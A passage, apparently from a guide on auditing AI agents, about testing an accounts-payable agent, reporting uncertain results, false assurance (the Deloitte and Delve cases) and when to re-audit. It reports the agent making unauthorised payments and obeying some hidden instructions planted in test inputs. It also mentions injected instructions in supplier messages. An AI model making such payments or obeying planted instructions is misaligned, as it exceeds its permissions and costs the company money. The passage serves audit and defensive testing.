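> Between 9 and 13 November 2026, the auditor gave a copy of the agent 300 different ordinary invoices. The agent made three unauthorised payments (money the company did not owe), a rate of 1% with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. If real invoices resemble the test invoices, the agent would make about 8 to 116 unauthorised payments a month. This finding is provisional. No standard sets an acceptable rate, so the auditor and the board agreed on limits before the test. Under those limits the measured rate is a C, but the interval runs from B to D. The copy had the model version, instructions, tools and permissions in force on 6 November, which the appendix lists. The auditor did not test invoices written to deceive the agent, or false notes in its memory. The result does not show that the agent resists fraud, or that later versions would perform the same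 way.

The report should also state which version of any outside risk list the auditor used. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran their privacy test against version 2.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy. In that version, the privacy risk covered leaks of personal data and had three mechanisms, two of which had tests. By version 3.0.0 they had renamed the risk, extended it to confidential business information and counted four mechanisms, but still only two had tests. Eticas redirects anyone who looks up the old name to the broader entry, so a reader without the version number could assume that the test also covered confidential business information.

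Eticas records each finding once, with its measured value, severity and threshold, and uses that record to produce the public summary, the client's report and any regulatory submission. This keeps the documents consistent, but someone still has to decide what to include in the shortest one. For the accounts-payable agent, one sentence is enough: "In 300 tests with ordinary invoices, the agent paid money the company didn't owe three times (provisional limits, fraud not tested)."

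### When to qualify a conclusion or decline to give one

Under the assurance standard ISAE 3000, an auditor qualifies a conclusion when a problem is material but confined to part of the subject. If missing evidence could affect the whole subject, the auditor declines to conclude.

| Situation | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| The payment system lost one week of last quarter's approval records | Qualify the conclusion, naming the missing week |
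| The only record of approvals is a log that the agent can edit | Decline to give a conclusion on approvals |
| The records are complete, and 40 of the 600 payments have no approval | Report that the company broke its rule |
| The agent obeyed 3 of 100 hidden instructions, and nobody has agreed on an acceptable number | Report the result without a conclusion |

The 40 unapproved payments are a clear failure, and an auditor shouldn't soften it by calling the result uncertain.

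Sometimes the company has to act before it can get a more precise estimate. Narrowing the interval for the accounts-payable agent would take about 1,200 runs, and the agent would keep paying invoices in the meantime. At the upper end of the current interval, 116 unauthorised payments of 5,000 euros each would cost 580,000 euros a month. Lowering the agent's payment limit to 500 euros would reduce that to 58,000 euros.

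The lower limit would also create work. If 1,000 of the month's invoices are for amounts between 500 and 5,000 euros, clerks would have to approve about 48 more payments each working day. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours a month. The company might accept this for a few weeks but not for a year, so the auditor should recommend a condition for lifting the restriction, such as an interval that lies entirely below 2%. Without such a condition, a manager may raise the limit on the weak evidence of one month without obvious problems.

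### False assurance

Careful wording can't make up for a poorly done audit. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, when a vendor hands over a SOC 2 report on its data protection, the customer usually relaxes and moves on. If the report is weak, the customer may be worse off than with no report, because it has stopped checking for problems.

#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

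In December 2024 Australia's employment department (DEWR) engaged Deloitte to review the system it uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) calls the review an independent check against operational policy, business rules and IT. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. According to Paoli (2025), the report cost $290,000, cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

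In a September letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said that its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The employment department had consented to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but the letter does not mention consent for the later uses.

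The letter also describes the review of AI output as following Deloitte's training and policies. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but on either one, the checks between the AI's draft and the published report failed.

The errors that Deloitte described don't show that its analysis of the IT system was wrong. But most readers can't repeat an analysis of government software, so if they look up the citations and find false ones, they have less reason to trust the analysis. An auditor of the accounts-payable agent should therefore disclose any use of AI in the audit, including in drafting, and have a person compare every figure and citation with its source.

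#### The allegations against Delve

In a disputed case from 2026, the anonymous group DeepDelver, in *Delve*, accused a company that automates compliance work of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and of generating identical reports for them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group alleged 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, and traces the group's investigation to a leaked internal spreadsheet.

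Delve denies the claims. It says independent auditors issue the opinions and its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Templates could explain much of the shared wording, so the similarity alone doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test.

Customers can still protect themselves by checking a report for details that could come from only one company. For the accounts-payable agent, these would include the test dates, the number of payments examined and a description of each failure.

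#### Is an imperfect audit better than none?

The argument for publishing imperfect audits is that other people can then check them. In the Australian case, correspondence from DEWR shows that the correction to Deloitte's report began when a welfare academic took concerns about it to a journalist, who then contacted the department. If the department had kept the report private, the false citations might still be in it.

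An imperfect audit can also reveal problems directly. The 300 runs gave only a rough estimate of how often unauthorised payments occur, but without those runs the board would know nothing about them. This benefit disappears if the company relaxes its other controls. Suppose a clerk had been checking 200 random payments a month, and the company ended those checks after receiving the audit report. It would have replaced continuing evidence about real payments with one week of tests. An imperfect audit whose limits are disclosed is better than none if the company keeps its other checks, and the report should recommend that it does.

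### How internal auditors are taking up AI risks

Internal auditors, who examine their own employer on behalf of its board, often use AI for the kind of drafting that went wrong at Deloitte. In a Gartner poll (2026), 60% used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and 30% used it for audit testing. The respondents were 743 audit professionals at a webinar, according to IT-Online, and may not be typical of the profession.

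*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions have assessments of their employer's AI in their plans. An assessment could mean reading a policy or running several hundred tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how many have tested an agent.

The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027* is an interim report on a survey of 797 senior internal auditors in Europe and the UK about 16 risks. The table compares the ranks of two of these risks, where 1 is the highest.

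| Question | Digital disruption, new technology and AI | Financial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 | 8 |
| Severity | 2 | 11 |
| Maturity of the organisation's risk management | 16 | 1 |
| Time and effort from internal audit | 8 | 5 |
| Adequacy of audit coverage | 12 | 1 |
| Confidence that coverage is proportionate to the risk | 15 | 1 |
| Increase in coverage | 1 | 10 |

Auditors' coverage therefore follows the maturity of a risk more closely than its severity. This is understandable, since financial audits have settled methods, but it leaves a serious risk with less coverage than auditors consider adequate. The category that includes AI ranks first for increased coverage, which suggests that auditors are responding. However, that category also includes other new technology, and none of the ranks is specific to agents.

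The Chartered IIA suggests that internal auditors may need to do more advisory work where risk management is immature. At the company with the accounts-payable agent, they could help write the payment rules. Someone else should then test the rules, because otherwise the auditors would be judging their own advice.

Confidence is also low. Optro's *Focus on the Future* reports that fewer than 30% of 213 audit leaders surveyed in 2025 felt confident auditing AI risks. Optro sells audit software and commissioned the survey, so it benefits from this finding. The IIA (2026), the profession's international body, surveyed North American audit leaders with Optro, then called AuditBoard, and found that only four in ten thought their teams were ready for AI-enabled fraud. Optro's part in both surveys is a reason for caution, but the surveys and Loupe's figure together suggest that many teams are assessing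 AI without much confidence in their ability to do it.

### What should trigger a new audit

The finding about last quarter's approvals will remain true because it concerns a past period, but the test result is a prediction about how the agent will behave and may become inaccurate when something changes. Liu and colleagues tell users of their risk tiers to reassess an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or deployment context. Their list omits incidents and revised standards, which can make an audit out of date even if the agent stays the same.

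| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model | Every test whose result depends on the model's behaviour |
| New tool | The agent can now issue credit notes | Tests of the tool, alone and in combination with payments |
| Wider permission | The payment limit rises from 5,000 to 10,000 euros | Tests of the limit, and any grade based on possible losses |
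| New data source | The agent starts reading messages from a supplier website | Tests with false information and hidden instructions in those messages |
| New use | The agent also pays employees' expenses | The scope, the criteria and most of the tests |
| Incident | The agent pays an invoice twice | Tests of that mechanism, and a search of past payments for the same error |
| Revised standard | A new edition changes a criterion that the auditor used | The comparison with the criterion, using the old results where possible |

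Most of these call for a partial audit. A new model doesn't alter last quarter's bank statements, and a lower payment limit may need only a quick check that it works.

Someone also has to notice when an event should trigger a new audit. The company can require the vendor to announce model updates, but it shouldn't rely on that alone. It could also run the same 30 test invoices every night. If an update raised the agent's failure rate to 10%, there would be a 96% chance of at least one failure in a night's run, assuming independent results. A rise from 1% to 2% would be much harder to detect, because the chance of at least one failure would increase only from 26% to 45%.

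### Expiry dates and event-based renewal

An audit report can expire on a fixed date or remain valid until one of the triggers occurs. Suppose a full audit costs 60,000 euros, a partial retest costs 8,000 euros, and the vendor updates the model every two months. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is realistic.

| Rule | Cost per year after the first audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
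| Full audit every 12 months | 60,000 euros | For ten months of the year, the test results describe a model that the company no longer uses |
| Retest after each update | 48,000 euros | A missed update means no retest, and nobody re-examines the whole system |
| Both, with the last retest forming part of the full audit | 100,000 euros | The cost may be hard to justify for an agent that can do little harm |

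Event-based renewal also misses changes outside the company. Attackers may find a new way to hide instructions in invoices while the agent, its tools and its permissions stay the same. Setting a fixed renewal date ensures that someone audits the agent again even if nothing about it has changed.

Using both rules seems worth the money for an agent that can make payments. The company can reduce the cost by giving findings different expiry dates. Results from attack tests might stay valid for six months, and findings about who is responsible for the agent for two years, unless a relevant trigger ends either period early. For the clerk's agent that chases late deliveries, a retest after each change and a short yearly review would probably be enough.

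### How a provisional method becomes a standard one

A method deserves to lose the label "provisional" when it meets four conditions.

The definition of what is counted in a rate has to be stable. If one auditor counts a payment made three weeks early as unauthorised and another doesn't, their rates aren't comparable. Auditors should be able to use the same definition in several audits of different companies without rewriting it.

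Independent auditors should also reach the same result. To check this, two firms could test identical copies of an agent without seeing each other's work and then compare grades. They would need enough runs that their grades would rarely differ by chance. With the limits used for the accounts-payable agent and a true failure rate of 1%, two auditors who each ran 300 tests would still give different grades about 37% of the time. With 1,200 tests each, this would fall to about 4%.

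The results have to predict real incidents, which is the hardest condition to check because companies act on the grades. A company whose agent gets a D may withdraw the agent's bank credentials, and the agent will then lose no money. A study that followed many agents after their audits might therefore find that those with a D lost no more than those with a B, even if the grades were accurate when given. A better comparison would use errors in real payments from the weeks just before the audit, before anyone could respond to the grade.

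Finally, the thresholds have to be public, so that another auditor can apply them and a reader can dispute them.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply different conditions when they promote a risk from emerging to established.

| Condition | Does Eticas require it for promotion? |
|---|---|
| Stable definition | Yes |
| Agreement between independent auditors | Not among its stated conditions |
| Results that predict incidents | Not among its stated conditions |
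| Public thresholds | No, and it publishes them only for worked examples |
| Mappings to outside frameworks | Yes |
| A completed list of mechanisms | Yes |

The difference is reasonable as long as readers understand that Eticas promotes concepts, not measurements. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that audits using the same risk names remain comparable "at the conceptual level" even if their tests differ. Two firms could therefore agree that they had both tested an agent for unauthorised actions, but calling the concept "established" doesn't mean that a C from one firm is equivalent to a C from the other.

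### Standardising early or late

Early standards would let a company compare two vendors' agents on the same invoices, under the same limits. They would also help researchers, who can't tell whether a grade predicts incidents until many auditors have used it in the same way. Waiting for a perfect method could therefore delay the evidence needed to improve existing methods.

But a poor measure is hard to remove once contracts and certificates depend on it. Suppose a standard adopted as its measure the share of invoices that clerks didn't correct, which rises when clerks check less carefully. An auditor who later proposed a better measure would be asking every certified vendor to risk a worse result.

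Early definitions also change. Eticas has 70 active subcategories of risk and has retired 25 others, about a quarter of the total. This suggests that many first attempts at a definition won't last, though not all the retired entries were mistakes, since some were merged into broader ones. Eticas keeps the retired entries and redirects their old names so that earlier reports remain readable.

A sensible compromise is to standardise the records before the grades. Auditors could agree now on what counts as an unauthorised payment, which details of the agent to record, and how to report the number of runs and failures. They could leave the limits between grades provisional and set a date for reviewing them. If a future standard sets the limit for a C at 0.8%, an auditor can regrade a report of three failures in 300 runs, but will need to repeat the test if the report gives only the letter C.
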